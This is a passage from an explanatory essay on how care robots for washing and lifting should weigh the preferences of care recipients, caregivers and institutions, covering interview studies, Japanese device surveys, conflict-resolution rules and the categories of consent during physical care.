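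These answers don't necessarily contradict the online experiment. The nine participants had just watched a prototype with obvious shortcomings, and someone can refuse a wash from that robot but still want one from a better robot. Their view deserves more weight as evidence about present robots, since they live with disabilities and had encountered the robot, but it is weaker evidence about the robots that developers hope to build.

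Some people refuse a robot's help for personal reasons unrelated to how well it works. In *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) interviewed 11 people aged 67 to 94 in their own homes, most of them in fairly good health. As a group, they preferred help with housework to help with care, though some thought robot help with care might suit people in other circumstances, such as those with dementia. A 74-year-old woman did not want a robot to help her bathe because her husband used to do it. "I don't need the memories," she said. Yet she was open to other close-contact help, such as brushing her teeth or fastening her clothes. A developer who asked her only where and how hard a robot may touch her would not learn of this objection.

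### When both sides choose the same robot

Care recipients and caregivers gave similar answers in a study of help with standing up. For *Exploring Embodiment Form Factors of a Home-Helper Robot*, Tsui, Baggett and Chiang (2025) held 24 focus groups in the United States and Japan with older people who either received care or gave it. The groups watched animations of three robots. The first was a humanoid with two padded arms. The second paired arms hanging from a ceiling track with a separate rolling seat. The third and simplest was a pole on wheels that locks itself to the ceiling and gives the person something to hold.

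Most participants in both countries preferred the humanoid, with 34 of 48 choosing it in Japan and 24 of 43 in the United States. People thought it could help them more as they aged. The study compared robots only with each other, so it does not show whether anyone would choose a robot over help from a person.

Like AIREC's developers, Tsui and colleagues saw no need for a robot to copy techniques that protect a caregiver's back, and they designed theirs around the person being helped. They also cite research in which nursing-home residents who practised standing up every day kept their mobility for longer. The pole gives only light support, so the person does most of the work. A humanoid could also give only light support, but it could do the whole lift instead, which is quicker and may be what a tired person asks for. A person's wish to be lifted this evening can therefore conflict with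 her wish to be able to stand next year, even if her caregiver has no preference.

### Who waits on a busy shift

Preferences that people express in an interview also have to be workable on an ordinary evening in a care home. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) reports a study of a not-for-profit senior-living community in the American Midwest, conducted in August and September 2021. The seven caregivers who took part were all women, with between one month and 26 years of experience. Some worked in the assisted-living section, which has 60 apartments and offers help with toileting and transfers at all hours. Others visited people in 85 independent-living apartments at set times to give lighter help.

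Assisted living had at least one caregiver for every ten residents, slightly better than usual, but residents still waited a lot. During one observation, a caregiver getting a resident ready for bed kept leaving her to help two others. Caregivers put toileting before requests such as iced water. That order is sensible because toileting is more urgent, but as one caregiver said, "small things are super important to them." How much a resident's preference counts depends partly on who else has pressed a call button, so a woman who likes to be moved slowly may get that in mid-afternoon but not at bedtime.

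The caregivers knew a great deal about what residents liked, and much of it was not written down. The electronic record listed the services they had provided and anything unusual, but not which blankets a resident wanted or in what order, so each new caregiver had to learn this. A robot trained on these records could learn that someone had helped a resident to bed at nine, but not how she wanted to lie. One caregiver said that residents sometimes don't know their own routine until they start working with somebody and notice what they like, so a questionnaire on the day the robot arrived would also miss some preferences.

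Stegner and Mutlu asked five caregivers to draw the robot they wanted. All of them drew a smiling humanoid on wheels with two arms. Those who worked in assisted living wanted it to lift residents, for instance off the toilet, and one wanted it to be waterproof so it could help with baths. They wanted to keep providing comfort and companionship themselves, and hoped the robot would leave them more time for both.

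Caregivers often provide comfort and physical care in the same visit, which is a drawback of this otherwise attractive division of labour. One caregiver described a resident who told her on shower day how nervous she was about repairs in her apartment. The caregiver calmed her down and told her to call whenever she needed help. If a robot had given the shower, someone would have had to visit separately to have that conversation. The older people in Korea who feared having fewer visitors may have had something like this in mind. Whether caregivers spend the time they save with residents depends on whether the institution lets them.

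All but one of the caregivers also thought the robot should follow a hierarchy of authority. One proposed that a nurse manager program its priorities and that caregivers interrupt it when something urgent came up. Another expected residents to give it orders too. A third recalled a resident saying she wanted somebody to kill her, as an example of a request a robot must not carry out. That example is a good reason for some limits, but a developer still has to decide what the robot should do when a resident orders it to stop washing her. Residents in this community were used to giving instructions. One handed her caregiver a list at bedtime: leave the night light on, clean the catheter bag, close the closet door.

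Stegner and Mutlu did not interview residents, so their study shows what caregivers believe residents want. Residents could decline to have a researcher watch their care, in which case the researcher waited outside.

### What institutions buy

Institutions' purchases are the clearest evidence of what they want, and Japan has the best figures. Japan's Care Work Foundation surveyed 8,955 care establishments as of 1 October 2025. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that among residential facilities, 66.7 percent used bed sensors every day and 9.1 percent used transfer aids. Across all types of service, 1.0 percent used robots that talk with residents.

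In a separate survey in autumn 2025, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked facilities which devices they had, whether they still used them and what they had paid. It received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35 percent.

| Type of device | Residential facilities that have it | Owners that no longer use it | Average price of one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | ¥254,000 |
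| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | ¥3,318,000 |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | ¥570,000 |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | ¥418,000 |

The percentages differ from the foundation's, presumably because one survey asked about daily use and the other about ownership, and because they grouped devices and facilities differently. In both surveys, monitoring devices are far more common than transfer aids. Few of these machines are robots like AIREC, the humanoid that lifted a manikin. The ministry counts powered suits that caregivers wear as transfer aids, along with machines that help with the lift.

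Actu Alt Plus finds the gap surprising because the ceiling on public subsidies is higher for transfer and bathing aids, at ¥1 million per device compared with ¥300,000 for most other devices. The prefecture of Chiba, next to Tokyo, pays three-quarters of the cost up to these limits, according to its guidance. At the average prices above, a facility there would still pay the least for a monitoring device, at about ¥63,000, compared with about ¥143,000 for a transfer aid and ¥2.3 million for a bathing aid, which is priced well over the ceiling.

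Japan's care insurance gives facilities another reason to choose sensors, even if their residents would put something else first. It pays a bonus, at a lower or higher rate, to facilities that use technology to become more productive. Of those that received only the lower rate, 61.6 percent told the ministry that they couldn't easily get the higher one because it was hard to install monitoring for every resident. Almost as many mentioned the difficulty of providing intercoms for all staff.

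Many of Japan's special nursing homes, which look after people with high care needs, are short of money and staff. In fiscal 2025, 49.1 percent ran at a loss, according to 日本時事新聞's *デイサービスの収支差率、6.2％から1.4％に低下 介護全体は4.3％ 厚労省の経営実態調査* (2026). 福祉医療機構 (2026), a public agency that lends to such homes, surveyed 935 of them and found that 64.0 percent did not have enough staff. They lacked 5.5 workers on average, up from 3.6 a year earlier.

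A home in this position will want machines that save time. A bed sensor saves staff a walk down the corridor, but a transfer aid may take longer than lifting by hand, because somebody has to fetch it and strap the resident in. That could be why almost a fifth of owners had stopped using their transfer aids, but the ministry's figures don't include their reasons. Risk probably matters too, since a bed sensor can miss a fall but can't drop a resident. The home also has more financial reason to prevent back injuries than rushed washing, because it has to replace an injured caregiver for weeks, while washing a resident too quickly costs it nothing that appears in its accounts.

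Facilities buy transfer aids partly for the residents' sake. Of the facilities that owned them, 94.1 percent said they wanted to reduce the physical and mental strain on staff, 83.4 percent wanted safer transfers for residents, and 46.0 percent wanted better care, which the ministry explains with examples such as supporting residents' independence. After using the devices, 83.9 percent had noticed less strain on staff and 33.2 percent had noticed better care. For toileting aids, better care was the most common reason, slightly ahead of efficiency and reducing staff strain. Institutions and residents can want the same purchase, but these are the institutions' own reports and no resident confirmed them.

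In the survey, facilities also reported who or what had prompted each purchase. For transfer and mobility aids, 68.3 percent named managers, 49.2 percent care staff and 43.7 percent the availability of a subsidy. The other options were the organisation's executives, the manufacturer's sales staff, a recommendation from another facility, and "other". Residents and their families were not on the list. The ministry may have left them off because they rarely propose such purchases, but the survey can't show whether that is true without including them as an option.

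Sensors change care even though they don't touch residents. Among facilities that used them, 40.4 percent had replaced fixed night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 35.8 percent made fewer rounds. Only 3.3 percent had cut night staff. Some residents may welcome fewer night visits, while others may miss them. Of the facilities receiving the productivity bonus, 61.2 percent reported less strain on staff, and 19.0 percent reported that residents slept better.

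### How well other people know what she wants

Managers, staff and relatives may not know what care recipients want well enough to choose for them. *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs* (Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) gives some reasons to doubt that they do. In its first study, five people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and eight care professionals in the United States and Mexico designed robots. The professionals imagined robots that would keep people company, remind them to take their medicine and raise the alarm if they wandered off. The people with cognitive impairments wanted more help with independence, memory and learning new things. "The machine shouldn't think for me," one of them said.

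In the second study, nine emergency-department workers designed a robot to check on the pain of people with cancer. Both cancer patients who took part were happy with how staff had treated their pain and didn't want such a robot. They preferred one that delivered supplies or made the nurses' work easier. Two patients are very little evidence. The researchers had recruited nine over a year, but seven could not take part in the full study, mainly because of severe illness, worsening symptoms and travel for treatment. Like Morgan, the man who wanted to spare his exhausted partner, the two patients may have been asking for what would help the people they depend on.

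Neither study covered intimate care. The best data on how well proxies predict someone's preferences come from medicine. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as resuscitation after a stroke. Their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to predict the answers and were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

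If a daughter predicted her mother's preferred robot settings as accurately as relatives predict decisions about resuscitation, she would get about three in ten wrong. She might do better, because she may have washed her mother hundreds of times and seen how she reacted, whereas nobody gets to practise predicting a decision about resuscitation. But she might do worse, because what feels right in a bath changes from day to day and because she has her own interests, such as finishing the wash sooner so that she can go to bed. She may also be too embarrassed to ask how her mother wants to be wiped, and so never find out.

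Proxies also tend to underestimate how good a care recipient's life is. In a 1994 American survey by Gerhart and colleagues, 18 percent of emergency-care providers thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 percent of people who had such an injury were glad to be alive. The providers were imagining their own lives, but the same mistake could easily affect what they choose for a patient. In dementia, relatives and staff usually rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does, typically by a few points on a common scale from 13 to 52. Relatives who are depressed or exhausted tend to give even lower ratings. Dementia can also make people less aware of their difficulties, so their own ratings may be unreliable too.

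A low rating of somebody's life could influence the choice of robot, even though it doesn't show how that person wants to be bathed. A son who thinks that needing help on the toilet must be unbearable might buy a machine to spare his father the caregiver's presence, when his father has long been used to her and enjoys the chat. Developers could measure this kind of error fairly cheaply with people who can answer for themselves. They could have a care recipient choose between two ways of washing her arm, ask her usual caregiver and a relative separately to predict the choice, and count how often each was right.

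## Whose preference should decide when they conflict?

Even if a developer knew exactly how every resident of a care home wanted to be washed and how every member of staff preferred to do it, some of them would disagree, and a robot can wash a person only one way at a time. If the developer doesn't choose a rule for such conflicts, the robot will usually follow the preferences of the people who supplied the most training data.

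### When everyone's labels train one model

Take an invented care home where a company collects 1,000 labels, each recording whether somebody preferred a fast wash or a slow one. Staff supply 800 of them because they are easy to reach, and residents supply 200. Three-quarters of the staff labels favour the fast wash, but only a tenth of the residents' labels do. The overall share for the fast wash is

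$$0.80\times 0.75 + 0.20\times 0.10 = 0.62$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 62 percent of comparisons gives the fast wash a score about 0.5 higher than the slow one. A robot that maximizes the score then chooses the fast wash every time, rather than 62 percent of the time. Every resident gets the fast wash, although residents chose the slow one in nine in ten of their labels. This happens because the company collected more labels from staff than from residents, not because anyone there decided that staff should overrule residents.

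The developer could count each resident label more than once. If each one counts w times, the share for the fast wash becomes

$$\frac{0.60+0.02w}{0.80+0.20w}$$

This drops below half once w is greater than 2.5, and the robot switches to slow washes.

| How the developer uses the labels | Share for the fast wash | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts once | 62% | Washes everyone fast |
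| Staff and residents have equal total weight (w = 4) | 42.5% | Washes everyone slowly |
| Only residents' labels count on speed | 10% | Washes slowly unless a resident chooses otherwise |
| Each resident has a separate model | Varies | Follows each resident's own labels |

Weighting the labels still produces one wash for everybody. The fast labels could come from a few residents who always want to get it over with, and those residents now get the wrong wash. The same pooled percentage could also arise if every resident wants a fast wash one day in ten, in which case the robot has to ask on the day.

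Separate models help the residents who always want a fast wash, but 200 labels split among 20 residents is ten each, which may be too few to train them. A developer would probably start each resident's model from the pooled one, so the staff's preferences would influence it again. If the pooled result counts as much as 20 of a new resident's own labels, she has to choose the slow wash five times in a row before the robot slows down.

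The simplest option is to let residents alone decide some matters. For example, the developer ignores what staff think about washing speed but still uses their labels on whether the wheelchair's brakes are on. Somebody then has to list these matters, and even washing speed affects other people if the next resident is waiting. Disabled people, philosophers, clinicians and care homes disagree about what belongs on the list.

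### The care recipient decides

The independent-living movement, in which disabled people campaign for control over the help they receive, would let the preference of the person receiving help decide nearly everything. In *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance*, Ratzka (1992) writes that the person who uses assistance should decide who does which tasks, when, where and how. Personal assistance, he writes, "means that the user is the boss." Users recruit and train their own assistants and fire them if necessary. Ratzka objects to the word "carer" because it leaves unclear that the person receiving help decides what has to be done. He accepts that people with learning or mental disabilities will need others to support them in this role.

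Much of this later entered international law. Article 20 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006, requires states to help disabled people move around "in the manner and at the time of their choice". Other articles protect their physical integrity and their privacy, wherever they live. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the UN body that monitors the treaty, applied it to everyday help in *General comment No. 5* (2017). The committee said that disabled people should be able to control their assistance and should not have to share an assistant without their free consent. People who communicate through facial expressions, body position or sounds have the same right to direct their help, and states must give them the support they need to do so.

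The best argument for letting the care recipient decide is that she is the only one who feels the wash, and she will have another tomorrow. Other adults choose how to wash and when to go to bed without having to justify it. The Committee counts such habits, including whether somebody likes to sleep in, as part of who we are. Robots strengthen the argument because, unlike human carers, they don't get sore backs or need to finish a shift.

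When a human gives the care, however, the user also has duties as an employer. Ratzka wants assistants to have proper contracts and wages, and the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants funding to reflect decent working conditions. A user who insisted on a lift that injured her assistant would be a bad employer. The view that the user is the boss is also harder to apply to people with advanced dementia, who may be unable to give instructions. When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after serious efforts, the Committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) calls for the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Relatives often guess wrong, but the standard can still affect care, because a daughter who asks what her mother would want may choose a different kind of wash from a nurse who asks what would be good for her.

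### Care as a relationship

Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, starts from the fact that everybody depends on other people, rather than from independent individuals making choices. Joan Tronto, a political scientist, and Berenice Fisher divide care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the physical work, and seeing from the recipient's response how well the work met the need. For example, a care worker might notice a woman's sore skin during a bath, a nurse might order a gentler daily wash, and a robot might give it. The nurse then has to learn how the woman reacted, or nobody will find out if the new wash hurts more than the old one.

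Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, argues that an organisation has to consider the needs of its care workers as well as those of the people they look after. She expects people to determine their own needs up to a point, but thinks professional expertise is sometimes necessary. She is also wary of satisfaction surveys. They treat a patient as a well-informed customer with a free choice, but a relative may know as much or more about the quality of the nursing. The same concerns could apply to the very high comfort ratings people give bathing robots.

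This view gives weight to what caregivers learn about a person by working with her, most of which a preference label leaves out. Bad arrangements also hurt caregivers physically, so it would be odd to design a lift as if it involved only one person.

But caregivers already have more power than the people they wash. Tronto warns of paternalism, in which caregivers assume they know best, and adds that professionals may have agendas of their own. If a developer gives both sides an equal say, the care recipient may still lose most disagreements. When a robot does the whole lift, the caregiver no longer risks hurting her back, but her judgement about the person's pain still matters. Sensors alone don't give the robot that judgement. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) explains that attentiveness, in Tronto's sense, means noticing a need and recognising a duty to respond to it,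 whereas an AI system only detects cues.

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's ideas into care-centred value-sensitive design, a method for designing care robots. A designer describes the setting, the care task, the people involved and the type of robot, then works out how the robot would affect attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. Slides on the method, *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, list lifting and bathing among the tasks that can change how designers rank these values. A ranking that suits lifting a patient in hospital may therefore be wrong for bathing someone at home.

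The method prompts good questions but doesn't settle disagreements. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that no known empirical study had used it, although Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, has since set out to make it usable in robotics. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) proposes extending the method to cover care workers' emotional work and the risk that employers exploit it.

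### Safety and best interests

Clinicians are responsible for preventing injuries, and the law often requires them to consider more than what a person says she wants. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who makes a decision for an adult who can't make it herself to act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values, consult her carers where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive option would work. An adult who can make the decision herself is free to make an unwise one.

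Safety deserves special treatment because some injuries take away later choices. A woman who breaks her hip may never again be able to choose between standing up and being lifted. A confused person may refuse a wash that she would have wanted if she had understood that her skin was becoming infected. A strong robot with a bad setting can injure everyone on the corridor. Older people and caregivers seem to share some of this thinking. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an international focus-group study by Draper and Sorell in which participants put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

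In *General comment No. 1*, the UN committee rejects best interests as a standard for adults and wants safeguards against abuse and undue influence to respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". Many governments have not followed this guidance. The Committee criticised Finland, for example, for the large number of disabled people who still had guardians, according to findings compiled by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

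Safety rules can also cover too little or restrict too much. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch want the safety of healthcare robots to include mental health, and a forced wash could badly frighten someone without physically injuring them. A manager has to explain a fall but probably not a year in which a resident never stood up, so managers have a reason to set the limits too tightly. Professionals also disagree with each other. Zhong and Schmiedel cite a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. Caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job, even if that meant some loss of dignity. Medical staff worried about filming and wanted to respect a request to stop at once.

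### Fair shares of scarce time

A care home has to look after many people with limited staff and probably only one robot, if it has any. Ratzka, who opposes such institutions, acknowledges that administrators have to keep to budgets, union agreements and state regulations. He says they write common rules because adapting every rule to every resident would lead to chaos.

Suppose ten residents are waiting for one robot to help them out of bed, and a quick transfer takes six minutes while a slow one takes nine. If the first resident chooses the slow transfer, the other nine each wait three minutes longer, 27 minutes in total. If everyone chooses it, the tenth resident waits 81 minutes instead of 54. Someone who is waiting may urgently need the toilet. So although it is the first resident's body, the pace of her transfer is partly the other residents' concern.

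Still, the home chose to buy only one robot. The Committee lists compulsory sharing of assistants as a defining feature of an institution, so it would not accept the queue as unavoidable. Tronto agrees that care needs can never all be met, but denies that more care for one person always means less of something else. With flexible scheduling, the robot could do the slow transfers last, when nobody else was waiting.

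A home can also treat residents fairly without giving them all the same wash. It could give each resident an equal weekly allowance of robot time beyond what their care requires. One woman might use hers for slow transfers and another for a long bath. The allowance limits how much each person can delay the others, and no manager has to decide whose wish is more important.

### A robot that weighs arguments

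In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose a more formal way to settle disagreements between a caregiver and a care recipient. They apply it to a robot that tests how frail an older person is, for example by asking the person to balance with their feet together. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it and the patient may not.

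The robot has two options, to repeat the test or not, and both start with a strength of 0.5. Each person's reasons have starting weights between 0 and 1, and so do the robot's own observations. A reason for repeating the test supports that option and attacks the other one. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting reasons and subtracts those of the attacking reasons. The result is E. With τ as the starting weight, the final strength σ is

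$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\tau+(1-\tau)\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E>0\\[2ex]\tau-\tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E\le 0\end{cases}$$

In the main example, every reason starts at 0.5. The caregiver has two reasons to repeat the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people who misunderstood the instructions deserve a second chance. The patient has one reason not to repeat it, lack of time. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the test.

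Then the patient loses their balance. This raises the strength of another argument, that the patient might fall, from 0.5 to 0.6. The risk of falling counts against repeating, so E drops to −0.1 and the strength of repeating drops to 0.495. Not repeating now has a strength of 0.505, so the robot changes its decision.

A patient can also give feeling unwell as a reason, and a report of severe tiredness strengthens it. Civit and colleagues don't work through this case, but their formula can have the uncomfortable result that the robot asks an exhausted patient to repeat the test. Suppose she has not lost her balance, and the caregiver has the same two reasons as before. Her tiredness raises the weight of her reason from 0.5 to 0.6, so E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and repeating wins by about 0.57 to 0.43. Even if her reason had the maximum weight of 1, she would only tie, because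 the caregiver's two reasons add up to 1.

Equal starting weights favour whoever can think of more reasons, often the caregiver, especially if the patient has dementia or is too tired to argue. Whoever draws up the list of reasons also has a lot of influence. Civit and colleagues developed their list with healthcare professionals and care recipients, and each side chose reasons from it before the session.

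Unequal weights raise the question of who sets them. In a second example, the patient wants to repeat a test if that's necessary for an accurate result, and this preference has a weight of 0.7. The caregiver doesn't want to repeat it because the waiting room is full. That preference has a weight of 0.9 and wins by 0.52 to 0.48. After some cancellations, the caregiver lowers their own weight to 0.6, and the robot switches to repeating the test. The patient gets her repeat test only because the caregiver became less busy and told the robot, and a less scrupulous caregiver could leave the weight at 0.9.

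Civit and colleagues consider giving caregivers' arguments about health more weight because of the caregivers' expertise, but warn that this could systematically put caregivers' preferences ahead of the care recipient's autonomy. Outside experts may not correct that bias. Zhong and Schmiedel cite another study by Kim and colleagues, in which experts from care services and the robot industry ranked technological innovation near the top of care robots' social benefits and autonomy lower down.

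The robot's observations can also matter more than either person's wishes. Civit and colleagues calculated the result for every possible combination of reasons, each starting at 0.5. The robot chose to repeat the test in only 1.6 percent of combinations when the patient wanted to and the caregiver didn't, and in 13.4 percent when the caregiver wanted to and the patient didn't. The main cause is the risk of falling, which counts against repeating the test whoever wants it. This caution is sensible for a balance test, but it means the method largely puts safety first while appearing to arbitrate between two people. The percentages count combinations, many of which may be rare in practice, and the method still needs testing in real use.

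Its advantage over pooled labels is that people can see the reasons and weights and challenge them. A care recipient's advocate could ask where the 0.9 came from. A developer could also make a patient's refusal decisive instead of weighing it against other reasons.

### How people in one nursing home settled such conflicts

The researchers Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot for a nursing home, and held two focus groups. Five of the 23 participants were residents. The robot would remind residents about therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room, but it would not wash or lift anyone.

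In the first conflict, a resident doesn't want to go to therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her before accepting a refusal, and a therapist said staff always try at least twice. But all the groups agreed that her refusal should stand in the end. Staff wanted the robot to tell them when she refused so they could step in if necessary.

Participants were less willing to defer to residents who wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. Residents had various reasons, and one didn't want to burden the robot. A caregiver replied that "in this case, safety comes first," because some residents can't judge the danger and staff may not be able to find them afterwards.

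The other conflicts were about privacy. Participants liked the idea of a robot that chatted about a resident's life but worried it would reveal something personal in the corridor, and they put privacy first. Caregivers also thought conversations with the robot should be confidential, except for information about a resident's physical or mental condition. A bathing robot would often raise this conflict. If it detected a bruise on a woman's thigh, staff would want to know, but she might not want to talk about it.

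The agreement about therapy is encouraging, but it was easy to reach because missing one session usually does little harm. Participants might have been less patient with a woman who refused to be cleaned after soiling herself. A robot that encourages a woman twice from the doorway is also very different from one that does so while touching her.

### Four rules in three difficult cases

A robot could resolve a conflict with a weighted sum, which turns everybody's preferences and risks into points and adds them up. It could also give the care recipient a veto, apply safety limits first and follow her preference within them, or refer the conflict to a human. The table covers three cases: the care recipient refuses washes for days, she wants to do part of a transfer herself although this makes a fall more likely, or she lives in a home where the staff want everyone up by eight.

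| Rule | Refuses washes for days | Wants a riskier transfer | Everyone up by eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The robot eventually washes her against her will | Depends on the points for a fall and for independence | She gets up if staff time outweighs her sleep |
| Recipient veto | No wash | She can refuse the full lift but can't get the one she wants | She can stay in bed but can't choose when the robot returns |
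| Safety limits, then her preference | No wash, unless the limits include hygiene | She gets it if the limit allows it | She sleeps in, if the robot is free later |
| Referral to a human | Somebody finds out why she refuses | A therapist assesses it with her | Depends on who reviews the rule |

None of these rules works alone, but they work well together when applied in a fixed order. If the person receiving care refuses, the robot does not touch her, or puts her down safely if it is already holding her. Safety rules limit what the robot may do to her, and within those limits she chooses how and when it helps. When residents want help at the same time, the home allocates it by a rule they can see. A human handles repeated refusals and disputed limits.

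A weighted sum works worst when a woman refuses a wash. Suppose her refusal counts for five points and each day without a wash adds one point in favour of washing. On the sixth day, the robot washes her by force. Giving refusal more weight only delays this. Badly defined safety limits can lead to the same result. "Never leave her unwashed for more than five days" restricts the woman and allows the robot to use force, unlike "never press harder than 20 newtons", which restricts the robot.

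A veto protects her from this, but it can also become an excuse for neglect, since a robot that records "refused" every morning saves the home some work. She may be in pain, dislike the time of day, find the robot frightening or have bathed once a week all her life. A caregiver who asks why can offer a basin and a cloth, another hour or another person. So when she refuses, the robot should stay away and tell somebody, much as the people in Zhong and Schmiedel's study wanted for therapy. If her health is in real danger, a human has to decide what to do and take responsibility for it.

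A woman with weak legs wants to stand for a few seconds and turn to the wheelchair herself while the robot steadies her, rather than be fully lifted. Suppose she falls once in 2,000 of these transfers, compared with once in 10,000 full lifts. With two transfers a day, she would fall about every three years instead of every fourteen. These rates are invented, but real ones would inform her decision better than a warning that standing is "unsafe". Standing practice may also help her keep her mobility, so always using the full lift carries risks too.

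A limit designed for the average resident would probably forbid her choice to stand. A better limit would let her stand but restrict how far she can fall, and the robot could meet it by keeping its arms close enough to catch her. She and a therapist could agree on the arrangement once and review it as her strength changes. Her caregiver has a say in part of it because he may have to lift her off the floor if the robot fails.

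The same rule should protect someone who wants the robot to do all the work. Ratzka criticises rehabilitation professionals who push disabled people to do everything themselves, because some disabled people then spend the whole morning getting washed and dressed and have no energy left for a job or friends. A developer who assumed that everyone wanted to take part in their own transfer would replace one professional ideal with another.

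The home's reasons for getting everyone up by eight are mostly about breakfast and shift times rather than safety. A weighted sum of preferences would probably still favour the rule, because the small convenience to each of many staff would together outweigh one woman's wish to lie in. But the Convention protects help with mobility at the time of a person's choice, and the Committee regards rigid routine as a sign of institutional life.

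The home should first ask who wants to get up early. If seven of the ten residents do and three would rather sleep, the robot can help the seven first and everybody gets what they want. The home needs a sharing rule only when more people want help at eight o'clock than the robot can serve. Residents could take turns, for example, with urgent toilet needs first. A resident who objects to the rule needs to be able to complain to somebody other than the manager who wrote it. The Convention requires safeguards for measures that affect a person's legal capacity, including freedom from conflicts of interest and regular review by an independent body. A care home could apply the same principle to a robot's timetable, for example by letting residents take complaints to an outside advocate with the power to change it.

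## What does consent require once the robot is touching someone?

Consent is needed on three occasions. First, somebody agrees to have the robot, usually in a purchase or admission contract. Later, the care recipient agrees to a particular task, such as a wash this evening. During the task, she either continues to agree or changes her mind. Agreement on one occasion doesn't cover the next, so a woman who signed for the robot in March can refuse it tonight, and a woman who asked for a wash ten minutes ago may now want it to stop. The contract is the easiest of the three to document but the least useful for determining whether the robot should continue.

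### Kinds of consent

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) takes its categories from the common law on deliberate wrongs such as battery. Many of its examples come from restaurants, but the categories also suit washes and transfers.

Actual consent is the person's own willingness. It is express if she puts it into words ("lift me now") and inferred if her conduct shows it, for instance when she leans forward and raises her good arm for the robot. The law usually treats the willingness itself as the consent and the words or gestures as evidence of it, so even a clear request gives the robot only evidence that she consents.

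Consent covers only what the person thinks she is agreeing to. If a head waiter asks "may I?" and a guest holds out their arms so that he can take their coat, the guest has not agreed to be patted down. A woman who nods when a robot asks "Ready?" has probably agreed to the lift, but not to the robot pulling up her nightdress first. The robot should therefore say what it is about to do.

Apparent consent means that a person has not agreed but the other party reasonably believes she has. For example, a nurse takes the blood pressure of someone who has never seen a doctor, not knowing that the patient hates being touched. A new resident who keeps still because she doesn't understand what a bathing robot is for also appears to consent. The law may excuse the nurse, although Sarathy and colleagues still consider the touch morally wrong, and the excuse disappears if the nurse knows about the aversion.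 So if a robot's log shows that a resident pushed the cloth away on Monday and Tuesday, the home can hardly claim it reasonably believed she consented when she kept still on Wednesday.

Consent is presumed when the other party knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked. This mostly applies in emergencies, such as pushing a child out of the way of a car. Presumed consent could justify a robot catching a woman as she falls, but not carrying on with her wash afterwards, because by then there is time to ask.

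Constructive consent goes further and allows minor, socially justified acts despite an explicit objection. For example, a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident even though the driver demands to leave. Sarathy and colleagues call this form controversial. The closest parallel in intimate care is when a robot is lifting a woman and she shouts "let go!" while she is a metre above the floor. The robot has to keep hold of her, but only until it can put her down.

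Reluctant consent may satisfy the law and still be a reason for the robot to change what it is doing. If a woman turns her face to the wall during a wash, for example, the robot should probably offer a pause or a human caregiver.

Besides granting or refusing consent, people also postpone it ("not yet"), withdraw it, or attach conditions ("only my back"). A robot that recognized only yes and no might treat "not yet" as a refusal for the whole evening, or "only my back" as permission for everything.

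Being asked before every small movement would be exhausting, so developers have to decide when the robot should ask. Sarathy and colleagues describe two people at a library table, where one can move books around freely until crossing an imaginary line down the middle. During a wash, the robot might cross such a line when it uncovers another part of the body or moves from the shoulder to the breast. Care recipients will draw these lines in different places, and developers can ask them where.

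### When a request passes through several machines

A resident may speak to one machine and be washed by another. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that consent weakens as one AI system hands a task to another. She may change her mind in the meantime. Later machines don't receive the conditions she set, and each may interpret a vague request a little more broadly. With robots, the result can also be physical and irreversible.

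Haklidir combines these risks in a score. With the weights from his worked example, it is

$$\Gamma = 0.4\,I + 0.2\,t + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,A$$

Here $I$ is how irreversible the action is, $t$ is the number of hours since consent divided by eight, $D$ is the number of steps in the chain divided by five, and $A$ is how vague the request was. All four run from 0 to 1. If Γ is above 0.45, the system has to ask again.

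In the example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse, which asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, which in turn asks a bedside robot to give it. Three hours later, the weighted score Γ is 0.495, high enough that the bedside robot has to ask before going ahead. After half an hour, Γ would have been 0.43 and the score alone would have let the robot go ahead, although it would have had no more information about what the patient wanted. Haklidir says the weights and threshold still need empirical work, but any weighted sum lets a short wait make up for a vague request.

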